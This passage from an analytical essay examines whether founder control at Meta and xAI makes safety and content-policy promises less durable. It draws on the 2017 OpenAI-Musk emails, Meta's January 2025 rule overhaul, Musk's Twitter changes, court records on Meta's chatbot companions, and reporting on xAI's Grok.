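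Investors may also be less of a threat than in the model. They would have to care enough about a particular promise to organise against it, and many hold shares in hundreds of companies, so removing a founder's control does not automatically expose a company to a revolt over its safety rules. But managers may drop an expensive promise long before any revolt, because they expect investors to want it dropped. Outsiders would then see a voluntary decision and might never learn how much investor pressure contributed to it.

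### Powerful chief executives and variable results

Research on large companies offers some indirect evidence. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested whether companies with more powerful chief executives get more extreme results, both good and bad. It built on theoretical work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz on how organisations reach decisions when individuals make honest mistakes.

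In Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 model, a larger group approves fewer bad projects because several people have to miss the same fault. It also approves fewer good ones because any of them may wrongly object. Suppose each reviewer approves 30% of bad proposals and 80% of good ones. If three independent reviewers must all agree, they approve only about 3% of the bad proposals, but also only 51% of the good ones. In a 1991 paper, Sah and Stiglitz also concluded that performance should vary less when more executives influence decisions, but they gave no general answer about whether average performance would be better.

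Adams and her colleagues examined 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding financial companies and utilities, over the period from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he was a founder, was the only manager on the board, or combined the main titles, such as chairman and president. They then compared how far each company's share returns strayed from what market movements would predict.

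Among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives, these unexplained average monthly returns had a standard deviation of 1.4%, compared with 0.7% among the fifth with the least powerful. The companies with powerful chief executives included both the best performers and the worst. The pattern remained for founders after the researchers allowed for differences such as company size, age, debt and industry. Companies led by their founders had unexplained monthly share-price movements nearly a fifth larger than average, and their profits and market value relative to assets also varied more. The results for the other measures of power were weaker, and combining titles had no clear effect.

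Founders may be more likely to run companies in volatile businesses, which would produce the same pattern even if their power had no effect. Adams and colleagues ran further tests for such problems and concluded that their results were consistent with power causing the variability. Founder power could also reduce variability, because a founder with most of his wealth in one company has more to lose from a reckless gamble than a manager with a varied portfolio.

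The study fits the idea that concentrated power produces larger swings, but it is limited evidence about AI promises. It measured share prices and profits, which can be erratic even when a company keeps every promise. It also measured power by founder status, titles and board seats and did not test voting control, so many of the founders in the sample may have been easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. The founder-run companies were more profitable on average than the others, so greater variability did not mean worse results for shareholders.

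### The dispute over control of OpenAI in 2017

Two founders of OpenAI made a version of the credibility argument to Musk in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, and Musk was its co-chair and one of its funders. Its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they were negotiating with him over a for-profit company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which messages to publish and redacted parts of some, so the selection may favour its side, but the emails are first-hand evidence of what each person proposed.

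In mid-September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted to appoint four directors, while the ordinary shareholders would elect three: Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman. The board would then grow to twelve or perhaps sixteen members. At sixteen, his appointees would hold a quarter of the seats, and adding or removing a director would need the agreement of all but one of the others. If the board had reached that size, Musk would have had much less power over the company than he now has over SpaceX.

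Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work). They acknowledged that Musk had told them he did not want to control AGI, but they worried that he would keep his control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary".

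This is close to Kydland and Prescott's problem. Musk may have fully intended to share power, but control would become more valuable as the company approached AGI, and his early majority on the board might have let him delay giving it up. Musk had apparently argued that the others' ability to leave protected them. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so their threat to leave would carry less weight when they needed it most.

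In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had kept their concerns to themselves because they were afraid of damaging the relationship, or of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They thought Altman had been a better counterbalance to Musk than they were. They had nearly agreed to Musk's terms before they spoke up, even though he did not yet control the proposed company. Speaking up may be harder for directors who owe their seats to a founder.

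They were also worried about Altman, and told him they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. They feared investor pressure as well as control by one person. If OpenAI bought a chip company through Tesla, they warned, Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman firmly committed to stay. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, his liaison Shivon Zilis told them in early October that he wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats. The emails show that people who worked closely with Musk doubted he would give up control, but they cannot show whether he would have, because the planned company was never formed on those terms.

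### Predictions

If founder control makes promises less durable, outsiders should be able to see Meta and xAI change their policies faster than other developers do, because fewer people have to agree. The comparison has to be between similar decisions, such as two edits to a system prompt or two revisions of a safety framework. Even then, speed alone would be weak evidence, because a small or hurried company may move quickly under any ownership.

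Developers controlled by one founder should also skip reviews more often. A controlling founder has little fear of dismissal if an untested product causes harm, and staff who know he has already decided may see little point in insisting on their review. If developers without a controlling founder skip reviews just as often when a competitor is ahead, competition is the more likely explanation.

If founder control makes promises easier to drop, changes in policy should also follow the founder's stated views. This test is more specific to founder control, because haste and competition don't explain why a company's content rules would change with one man's opinions. A case fits the prediction well if the founder changes his mind in public before his company changes its rules. If he speaks afterwards, he may only be defending a decision that others made. Even when he speaks first, the timing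 is the only evidence unless documents or witnesses connect him to the decision.

If founder control makes promises easier to drop, policies at founder-controlled companies should tighten as well as loosen. A founder who can loosen a rule quickly can tighten it just as quickly, and may do both within a year. Steady commercial pressure, by contrast, would mostly push companies to weaken rules that cost them money. If nearly all the changes at Meta and xAI saved money or helped them catch up with competitors, the effect of founder control would be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary business incentives. The clearest evidence for founder control would be a founder dropping a promise that cost little to keep, or changing a policy even though the change was likely to lose the company money.

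## New content rules announced without the usual review

Meta trains its models partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and xAI trains Grok on posts on X, which Grok can also search when it answers a question. Both companies also offer their chatbots inside these networks. A change in what people may post can therefore affect what the models learn and where their output spreads.

Musk abruptly changed Twitter's content rules several times in his first two months as owner, in late 2022. Zuckerberg announced a similarly abrupt overhaul of Meta's rules on 7 January 2025. Meta's case is easier to judge because the company had published a procedure for changing its rules, so outsiders can tell which steps it skipped.

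### Meta's promises about how it would change its rules

According to Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018), policy staff met every two weeks to discuss possible changes to the Community Standards, Meta's public rules. A proposal normally came before the meeting twice. The policy team first introduced the problem, then collected views from inside and outside the company, examined the data and drew up options. It then returned with a recommendation, which specialists in safety, law, counterterrorism and other fields could discuss. Facebook also said it would publish the minutes.

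Meta added a broader commitment in March 2021, when it promised in its *Corporate Human Rights Policy* to follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under this voluntary standard, companies should look for harm their decisions may cause and prevent it. Meta promised to carry out such checks, known as human rights due diligence, and to pay particular attention to groups at heightened risk.

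Meta restated part of this on 12 November 2024, eight weeks before the overhaul. In *Stakeholders help us develop community standards* (2024), it said that whenever it revised the Community Standards, it would consult the people most affected and publish a summary of the consultation next to the new wording. It listed religious minorities, LGBTQI+ people and people with disabilities among those it tried hardest to hear from.

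These promises covered how Meta would make its rules but didn't limit what rules it could choose. Meta could have listened to every affected group, rejected all their advice and still kept its promises.

### What changed on 7 January 2025

Since 2016 Meta had paid independent organisations to check claims on its networks, and had reduced the reach of posts they rated false. Zuckerberg ended this programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, modelled on X's system. Users write and rate the notes. According to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), a note appears only if enough contributors who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. A note adds context to a post without reducing its reach. Meta launched the system in March 2025 and kept its fact-checkers in other countries.

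Meta also loosened its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". It deleted a rule against claiming that a protected group does not or should not exist. The policy still bans many insults, but users may now allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. They may also argue for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender, as CNN (2025) reported. In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) compared the old and new wording and found that Meta had removed every mention of the offline violence that hate speech might cause.

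Some of these changes made existing practice public. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, found that Meta's unpublished guidance had already allowed calls to exclude transgender people from sports. Under the new policy, ordinary reviewers leave up calls to exclude transgender people from bathrooms, which Meta had previously allowed only after review by a specialist team.

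The change in enforcement probably affected more posts than the new wording did. Meta's automated filters had scanned for violations of any rule. After the change, they focused on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and Meta generally acted on less serious violations only after a user reported them. Meta also set a much higher confidence threshold for automated removals.

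Meta began recommending political posts again, ending restrictions it had introduced in 2021. Zuckerberg said users had once asked for less politics but now wanted it back.

### Six weeks and about a dozen advisers

The fullest account of the decision is a New York Times article from January 2025, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's sprint to remake Meta for the Trump era*. It relies on four current and former employees and advisers for what happened, and on more than a dozen people for Zuckerberg's motives. None of the four had permission to speak publicly, and Meta declined to comment.

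By this account, Zuckerberg decided on sweeping changes after visiting President-elect Donald Trump in Florida around Thanksgiving 2024. He gathered no more than a dozen people, including the policy executives Joel Kaplan and Kevin Martin and the head of communications, David Ginsberg, and insisted that nothing leak. They worked over video calls and late-night group chats, and Zuckerberg led the revision of the hate speech policy. He was ready to announce the changes by New Year's Day. The process took about six weeks, while policy changes at Meta generally took months.

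Staff across the policy division could usually read and comment on major revisions, but this time most had no chance to. The announcement surprised even employees on the policy and integrity teams. Two employees who saw the new training materials called some of them confusing and contradictory. Meta locked access to the materials two days after the announcement, by which time The Intercept had published excerpts.

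People outside the company confirmed parts of this on the record. Eleven organisations in a civil rights advisory group, which Meta had convened for years, wrote to Zuckerberg on 14 January that Meta had not consulted them. In the letter, which GLAAD published as *Meta civil rights advisory group's grave concerns with content policy changes* (2025), they called this a failure to engage "even its own advisory group". *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, as saying that the revision of the hate speech policy "came as a surprise to us".

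Zuckerberg announced the changes himself, and three days later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he now had "a much greater command" of what he thought the policy should be. Kaplan and Martin reportedly supported the changes enthusiastically, and Zuckerberg had long discussed similar complaints about the policing of speech with Marc Andreessen, a Meta director. But the decision was unilateral, because Zuckerberg did not need their agreement.

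The changes also lacked deliberation because Meta skipped much of its usual consultation and review. Zuckerberg and his advisers did spend six weeks on them, but they chose who could object and left out many of the people whose job was to look for problems.

### Why the Oversight Board could not stop it

Zuckerberg proposed the Oversight Board in 2018, when Facebook was under heavy criticism, and it began taking cases in 2020. Meta funds it through a trust, committing $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot amend the Board's charter without the consent of the trustees and a majority of the Board.

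The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post, and Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. On the rules themselves, the Board can only make nonbinding recommendations, either when it decides a case or in a longer policy opinion that Meta requests. Meta had requested opinions on other subjects, including Covid-19 misinformation, but it did not consult the Board about the overhaul before announcing it.

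The Board also applies human rights standards, so it can depart from the wording of Meta's rules. In a case about South Africa's apartheid-era flag, it found that two posts broke a rule, but a majority still decided to leave them up. It could in principle use the same standards to order the removal of a post that the new rules permit. But it would have to do so one case at a time, and it takes only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives.

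On 23 April 2025, the Oversight Board published its first decisions since the overhaul. They covered eleven posts, and the Board ordered Meta to take down five of them, two attacking migrants and three supporting the British riots of 2024. The January changes did not affect the outcome of any case, but the Board criticised Meta in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It added that Meta had not made public what human rights checks, if any, it had carried out beforehand.

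The Board also made 17 recommendations, some about the overhaul. It asked Meta to assess how the new rules affected LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and users in poorer countries, and to report its progress every six months. It wanted Meta to compare Community Notes with fact-checking, especially when false information spreads quickly and endangers the public. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, because the word implies that being transgender is an ideology.

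In June 2025, Meta replied on the page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) that it had assessed the risks before the announcement, taking into account that other policies still applied and that users could report harmful posts. It promised to consider whether the recommendations were feasible.

At the end of 2025, Meta was still considering the human rights assessment, the comparison of Community Notes and the change of wording. It listed all three as "Assessing Feasibility" in its status report for the second half of the year. It had begun to look at options for the assessment and was deciding how to share information about the notes. In its human rights report of August 2026, Meta repeated that it had assessed the risks beforehand, but did not describe the findings. It also said that after the changes took effect, it had discussed their impact with outside groups during 2025.

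Meta may well have carried out a serious assessment in private, but users have little reason to rely on one that nobody outside the company can read. Meta had also promised to publish a summary of its consultations.

Meta did ask for the Oversight Board's advice before taking Community Notes to other countries. The Board accepted the request in November 2025 and replied in March 2026. *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout* concluded that the notes could improve debate if Meta introduced them with enough speed, scale and protection against manipulation. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reported that the Board also warned of "significant human rights risks" if Meta expanded the system carelessly. Meta was evidently able to consult the Board on this subject, but had not done so when Zuckerberg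 wanted a quick change.

### Zuckerberg's reasons

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, the video announcing the overhaul, Zuckerberg (2025) argued that Meta's filters removed too many innocent posts. Even if they wrongly removed only 1% of posts, he said, that would affect millions of people. He called the fact-checkers politically biased and said the rules on immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He admitted that the new system would catch "less bad stuff".

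Critics of Meta had argued for years that its moderation made mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's recognition that automated moderation had caused many errors, some of which had censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions evenly, not just on disputed topics in American politics. Fact-checkers rejected the charge of censorship, pointing out that Meta alone decided what to do with the posts they checked.

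The timing suggested a political motive. Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg, said the changes were "probably" a response to those threats. Meta was also fighting a federal antitrust case and had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. McConnell, speaking for himself, said the decision looked like "buckling to political pressure". Zuckerberg denied trying to appease the new administration but acknowledged that the election had influenced him.

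Mark Zuckerberg had held some of these views for years. He defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019, and in August 2024 he wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had wrongly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19. His public views changed before the rules did, as we would expect if the rules follow the founder's views. But the presidential election took place between the letter and the new rules, and it gave any American social network a reason to move in the same direction.

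### Mistakes and harm since the change

Meta's estimate of its mistakes was lower than the 1% in Zuckerberg's example. Kaplan wrote on the day of the announcement that in December 2024 Meta had removed less than 1% of the content posted each day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. By that estimate, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.2% of content. Because it was removing millions of items a day, that would still have meant hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily.

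In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. A company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment hasn't improved, so the share of removals that are wrong is a better measure of accuracy. For the third quarter, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, which puts the error rates below 10% and 13%, near the lower end of Kaplan's earlier range. Accuracy may have improved, but probably by less than the fall in the number of mistakes suggests.

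The first-quarter report also showed small increases in harmful content on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increases partly to people posting more such content and partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. The increases were much smaller than many critics had feared. In Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, ten current and former employees had said the changes would probably increase harmful speech substantially.

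These percentages cover only posts that break the current rules. If Meta permits an insult that it used to ban, the insult disappears from the figures however often people post it. Meta's data therefore cannot show whether the new hate speech rules caused harm, which is a good reason for the separate assessment the Board requested.

Surveys have not shown whether abuse on Meta's networks increased after the overhaul. In June 2025 GLAAD and two other campaign groups published a survey of about 7,000 users, one in six of whom said they had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on the networks. But the respondents chose to take part, and there was no similar survey from before the overhaul to compare it with.

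### Musk's rule changes at Twitter in late 2022

Musk made his first promise about content rules on 28 October 2022, the day after he bought Twitter. He posted that the company would form a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and would not make major content decisions or restore banned accounts until the council had met.

Musk broke the promise three weeks later, on 18 November, when he restored several banned accounts. The next day he restored Trump's, after about 52% of voters in an online poll supported it. The council never met. Musk later said he had agreed to it because activist groups had promised in return not to drive away advertisers, and that they had broken the deal. Civil rights groups that had met him denied making such a deal. Even if they had made one, he had announced the council to all users without mentioning the condition.

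Twitter already had an advisory body, the Trust and Safety Council, set up in 2016. About 100 independent organisations and experts advised it on subjects such as child exploitation, harassment and suicide. On 12 December 2022 Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before its members were due to meet company staff. The council had no power to block Twitter's decisions. The email was signed "Twitter", but Musk had publicly attacked the council's record a few days earlier, and it is very unlikely that anyone dissolved it against his wishes.

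Two days later, on 14 December, Musk broke a promise he had made in November. He had written that his commitment to free speech extended to not banning an account that tracked his private jet, even though he considered it a risk to his safety. Twitter suspended the account and introduced a rule against sharing a person's live location. Musk said a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son.

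On 15 December Twitter used the new rule to suspend several journalists, including reporters from the New York Times, CNN and the Washington Post. Some had written about the jet account or linked to it. Musk accused them of posting "assassination coordinates", which they denied. He then held another poll, in which about 59% voted to restore the accounts immediately. Twitter kept the rule but began restoring the accounts within about two days, though some of the journalists had to delete posts first.

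The shortest-lived change came on 18 December, when Twitter banned users from promoting their accounts on rival networks, including Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon and Truth Social. Even a link in a user's profile could break the rule. Many users objected, among them people who had supported Musk, and Twitter withdrew the policy within about a day. Musk apologised and promised to put future major policy changes to a vote.

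Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, resigned on 10 November. A week later he wrote in the New York Times that a company that sets its policies by edict has little need for a team to develop them. He wrote this before the December changes, so he could not have shaped his account to fit them, but he had disagreed with Musk and may have judged him harshly.

### X's rules since then

Musk soon broke his promise to hold votes. In April 2023 Twitter removed its explicit 2018 ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people without holding one. In early 2024 X brought back a weaker version, under which it would reduce the reach of such posts. After conservative users complained, it limited the rule to places where local law required it, its third change to the policy in about a year.

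After dropping its ban on promoting rivals, Twitter restricted links to them in other ways. In April 2023 it stopped users from liking or reposting many posts with links to Substack, a newsletter company that had just announced a competing feature. It lifted the restriction within days. In August 2023 the Washington Post found that X was delaying links to several rivals and news sites by about five seconds, and X began removing the delay the same day. The company had not published either restriction as a rule, so users could discover them only by noticing that links did not work properly.

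The rule against sharing live locations has lasted much longer. X kept the rule when it later revised its policy on private content, and the jet tracker's owner continued posting on the network with a 24-hour delay.

### How the two founders' decisions compare

| Change | Earlier promise | Evidence of the founder's part | Normal step skipped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's overhaul, January 2025 | To consult affected groups and publish a summary | His own statements and staff accounts | Outside consultation and wider staff review | No withdrawal reported by August 2026 |
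| Restored accounts at Twitter, November 2022 | To wait for a new council | His own posts | The council's review | Most restorations stood |
| End of the Trust and Safety Council, December 2022 | None specific | Inference from his criticism | Discussion with members | Permanent |
| Live-location rule, December 2022 | Not to ban the jet account | His own posts | Advance notice to users | Suspensions of journalists: about two days; rule: years |
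| Ban on promoting rivals, December 2022 | None specific | His apology | Advance notice to users | About a day |

Meta skipped more review steps than Twitter did, partly because Twitter had fewer in place. By mid-December 2022, Musk had dismissed about half of Twitter's staff and closed its advisory council, and he had never set up the new council. Zuckerberg bypassed Meta's review procedure but left it in place, so the company could use it again when it wanted advice on Community Notes.

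Twitter's greater speed also made its mistakes easier to see. Musk tried rules out on the public and dropped some within days, while Zuckerberg prepared his changes in secret and kept them. No shareholder or director could have forced Musk to withdraw the ban on promoting rivals, so its quick withdrawal shows that a founder with full control can respond to complaints fast. It also shows that users could not rely much on any rule announced that month.

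Musk's decisions are stronger evidence that policy followed one man's views. Within six weeks, while advertisers were leaving, he loosened the rules on banned accounts and tightened those on information about his own movements. Ordinary commercial pressure is unlikely to have produced that combination. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, though the rule changes were only one of several possible causes.

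Meta's overhaul is harder to attribute to founder control, because it also suited the company's political interests. A chief executive with no special voting rights might have loosened the same rules after the election. But he would have had more reason to show his policy staff and advisers the plan first, since he could have lost his job if it went badly.

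## Product decisions made over safety staff's objections

When Zuckerberg rewrote Meta's content rules in January 2025, most of the employees who would normally have commented never saw a draft. Safety staff could object to some chatbot decisions made before and after that, but Meta and xAI went ahead with much of what they opposed. Meta let teenagers use AI companions, which are chatbots with a personality that people can befriend or flirt with, and did not add the parental controls some employees wanted. xAI trained Grok on sexual material and later gave every X user a photo-editing tool, although X's safety staff had warned that people could use its AI tools to make sexual images of children.

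A written objection shows that someone at the company saw the risk in advance, but it doesn't show that the founder overruled the objection. Safety staff can also be wrong, and part of a chief executive's job is to decide which warnings justify changing a product.

### Warnings about Meta's companions

The Meta documents came out through a lawsuit that was not originally about chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers of Facebook and Instagram to children, shortly before Meta released its companions. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that the state won the right at a hearing on 7 November 2025 to include chatbot records. Meta had objected that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible". Extracts became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial began.

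Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described emails and messages in which Meta's safety staff objected to letting adults have romantic companions that played someone under 18. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating these companions, because they sexualised minors.

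Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, wrote in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use for the company's AI companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. He thought a public backlash was inevitable. Clegg was one of the company's most senior executives, so the doubts extended beyond the child safety team.

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

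In March, two Meta employees exchanged messages about parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employees also mentioned that staff were working on romantic chatbots that the company would allow people under 18 to use.

### The evidence of Zuckerberg's part

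Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so the evidence of his views comes entirely from other people's notes and messages. According to those notes, he agreed with Sinha and Davis on the point they raised. In February 2024, an employee whose name is withheld in the court papers wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to use underage companions for romance. The employee also wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

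Zuckerberg apparently agreed with his child safety staff about adults and underage characters, but he rejected their advice on parental controls and wanted looser rules in general. His reported limits did not clearly cover 16- and 17-year-olds, or romantic conversations that were not explicit.

Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". The accusation has some merit, because the state chose which extracts to file and was trying to win a case. But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also argued that even these extracts showed Zuckerberg "giving the direction" that explicit companions should not be available to younger users. Stone thereby confirmed that Zuckerberg had personally helped set the rules. This on-the-record statement by Zuckerberg's own company is better evidence of his involvement than any of the staff messages.

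The meeting summary is middle-grade evidence because someone else wrote it. It is more reliable than most such accounts because its author wrote it around the time of the meeting, long before chatbots became part of the lawsuit. The message about parental controls is weaker because its author was repeating what the generative AI leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and they could have used his name to end an argument. Still, in the statements that Reuters and Engadget published, Meta did not specifically deny that he had rejected the controls.

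Zuckerberg gave similar reasons under oath for lifting Instagram's temporary ban on cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. In a recorded deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He did not consider the examples people gave him clear evidence of harm.

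This makes the February 2024 summary more believable, since the reasoning is similar. It also suggests that he wants fairly strong evidence before he will restrict a product. That standard is defensible for an established feature, but it is hard for safety staff to meet with a new product, because nobody has data on the harm until people have used it.

Zuckerberg made the decisions on the companions unilaterally, but apparently after deliberation. Staff made proposals, senior people objected, and the question reached a meeting with him. The objectors were heard but had no power to block his decisions. The documents do not show that Meta skipped a required step.

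### Chatbot standards and later restrictions

Meta's AI companions became a public controversy in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal found that they would take part in sexual role play with users of any age, and that some of the characters were sexualised minors. The Journal also reported that Meta had promised celebrities to keep their licensed voices out of sexual conversations, but the chatbots used them there anyway. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, the Journal also reported that Zuckerberg had wanted looser limits. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young people.

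In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal standards for what its chatbots could say. The standards allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages.

Meta told Reuters that the passages were a mistake and that it was changing its policies. It told Engadget that they were hypotheticals rather than actual policy, and that it had removed them. Neither explanation accounts very well for why so many departments approved the passages.

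No public evidence shows that Zuckerberg read or approved the standards. They fit the position that others attributed to him in 2024, since his reported limits did not rule out romantic conversation short of explicit sex. Staff may have written down what they thought he wanted, but that is an inference, and the approvals support another explanation, that Meta's ordinary review failed. Having several reviewers with separate responsibilities should have made a bad rule less likely to pass, but they all missed the problem or accepted it.

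Within weeks of the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. In October 2025 it announced plans for parental controls, about nineteen months after the message saying that Zuckerberg had rejected them. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, and by then it was calling parental controls a "promise" it was committed to delivering.

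The timing suggests that Meta paused more because of outside pressure than because it had changed its mind. It announced the pause three days before the documents became public and ten days before the trial. It had fought the release of the chatbot records and knew roughly what they contained.

### What the New Mexico trial established

On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the risks of its networks or failing to disclose them. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors estimated how many people under 18 in the state had used the networks because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375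 million in total. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, called this phase of the case "a basic deception claim".

Chatbots were a small part of the case. The state's summary of its allegations in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) covers deceptive safety claims, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design, but doesn't mention chatbots. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that Meta's rules for its chatbot companions were unlawful.

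Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, testified as an expert for the state that Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time in internal tests, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That was the worst result, and companies design such tests to provoke failures, so it doesn't show how often teenagers received harmful replies in ordinary use. But the testimony suggests that Meta had measured the problem itself.

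In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta's networks were a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with the rights of the general public. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage.

Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its age checks and other safety tools. Yet in his brief findings on chatbots, he wrote that the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use them as intended. He concluded that Meta should have expected teenagers and others to misuse the chatbots.

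He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors. The order on adults is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted in January 2024.

The protections apply only to children in New Mexico (Education Week, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Meta would appeal. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 51 other attorneys general. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Torrez told Gioino (2026) that he had hoped the deal would include New Mexico's direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors.

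The judgment contains no finding about Zuckerberg's role. Meta was the defendant, and the state did not need to prove which executive had made each decision. The judgment therefore does not strengthen the account of a "Mark decision" on parental controls.

### xAI's turn to sexual content

xAI had a different attitude to sexual material from most of its larger competitors, and for a time it publicised the fact. The fullest account of how this came about is an investigation for the Washington Post, published in February 2026. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking. They also obtained internal documents. Some of their sources were anonymous, and many of the details rest on two people. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

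In spring 2025, xAI asked members of its human data team, which manages the workers who label Grok's answers to teach the model which ones are good, to sign a waiver. The waiver warned that the job would involve "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and could cause psychological stress. The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Human resources later sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

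xAI also changed its labelling rules. Three people said that the company had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. According to two people, that had changed by summer 2025. One worker on the image generator said it had become acceptable to label AI-made nude images. Another said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Because these changes affected Grok's training, xAI could not fully undo them by editing a system prompt.

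After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much more time at xAI and sometimes slept at the office. Two people said he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. It tracked how long people spent conversing with Grok. A company can raise this figure by making its chatbot more useful or harder to stop using.

xAI tried the second approach with at least some of its companions. Weeks after Musk's return, it released Ani, a flirtatious character in the style of Japanese animation. The Post obtained and verified the instructions for Ani, which told it to demand the user's undivided attention, behave jealously and be ready for sexual conversation. Instructions for other companions told them to build an emotional bond and keep the conversation going.

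### Warnings before the release of image editing

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers of a more serious danger, according to two people. In meetings and messages, they said the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly in breach of the law. X's usual method of catching sexual images of children would miss newly edited pictures, because it compared uploads with a database of known illegal images.

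Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety staff also struggled to work out which xAI team to warn, even though the companies had merged in March 2025. Some warnings may therefore have failed because of poor organisation rather than because senior leaders considered and rejected them.

xAI itself had very few people working on safety. Two people said that its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as help with cyberweapons, so it would not necessarily have handled sexual images in any case. Other safety work fell to a small group of senior leaders. Three of them, whose responsibilities included product safety and model behaviour, announced their departures in early December. The Post did not report why they left, so it would be a mistake to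 treat the departures as a protest, but they left xAI short of senior safety staff just before an important release.

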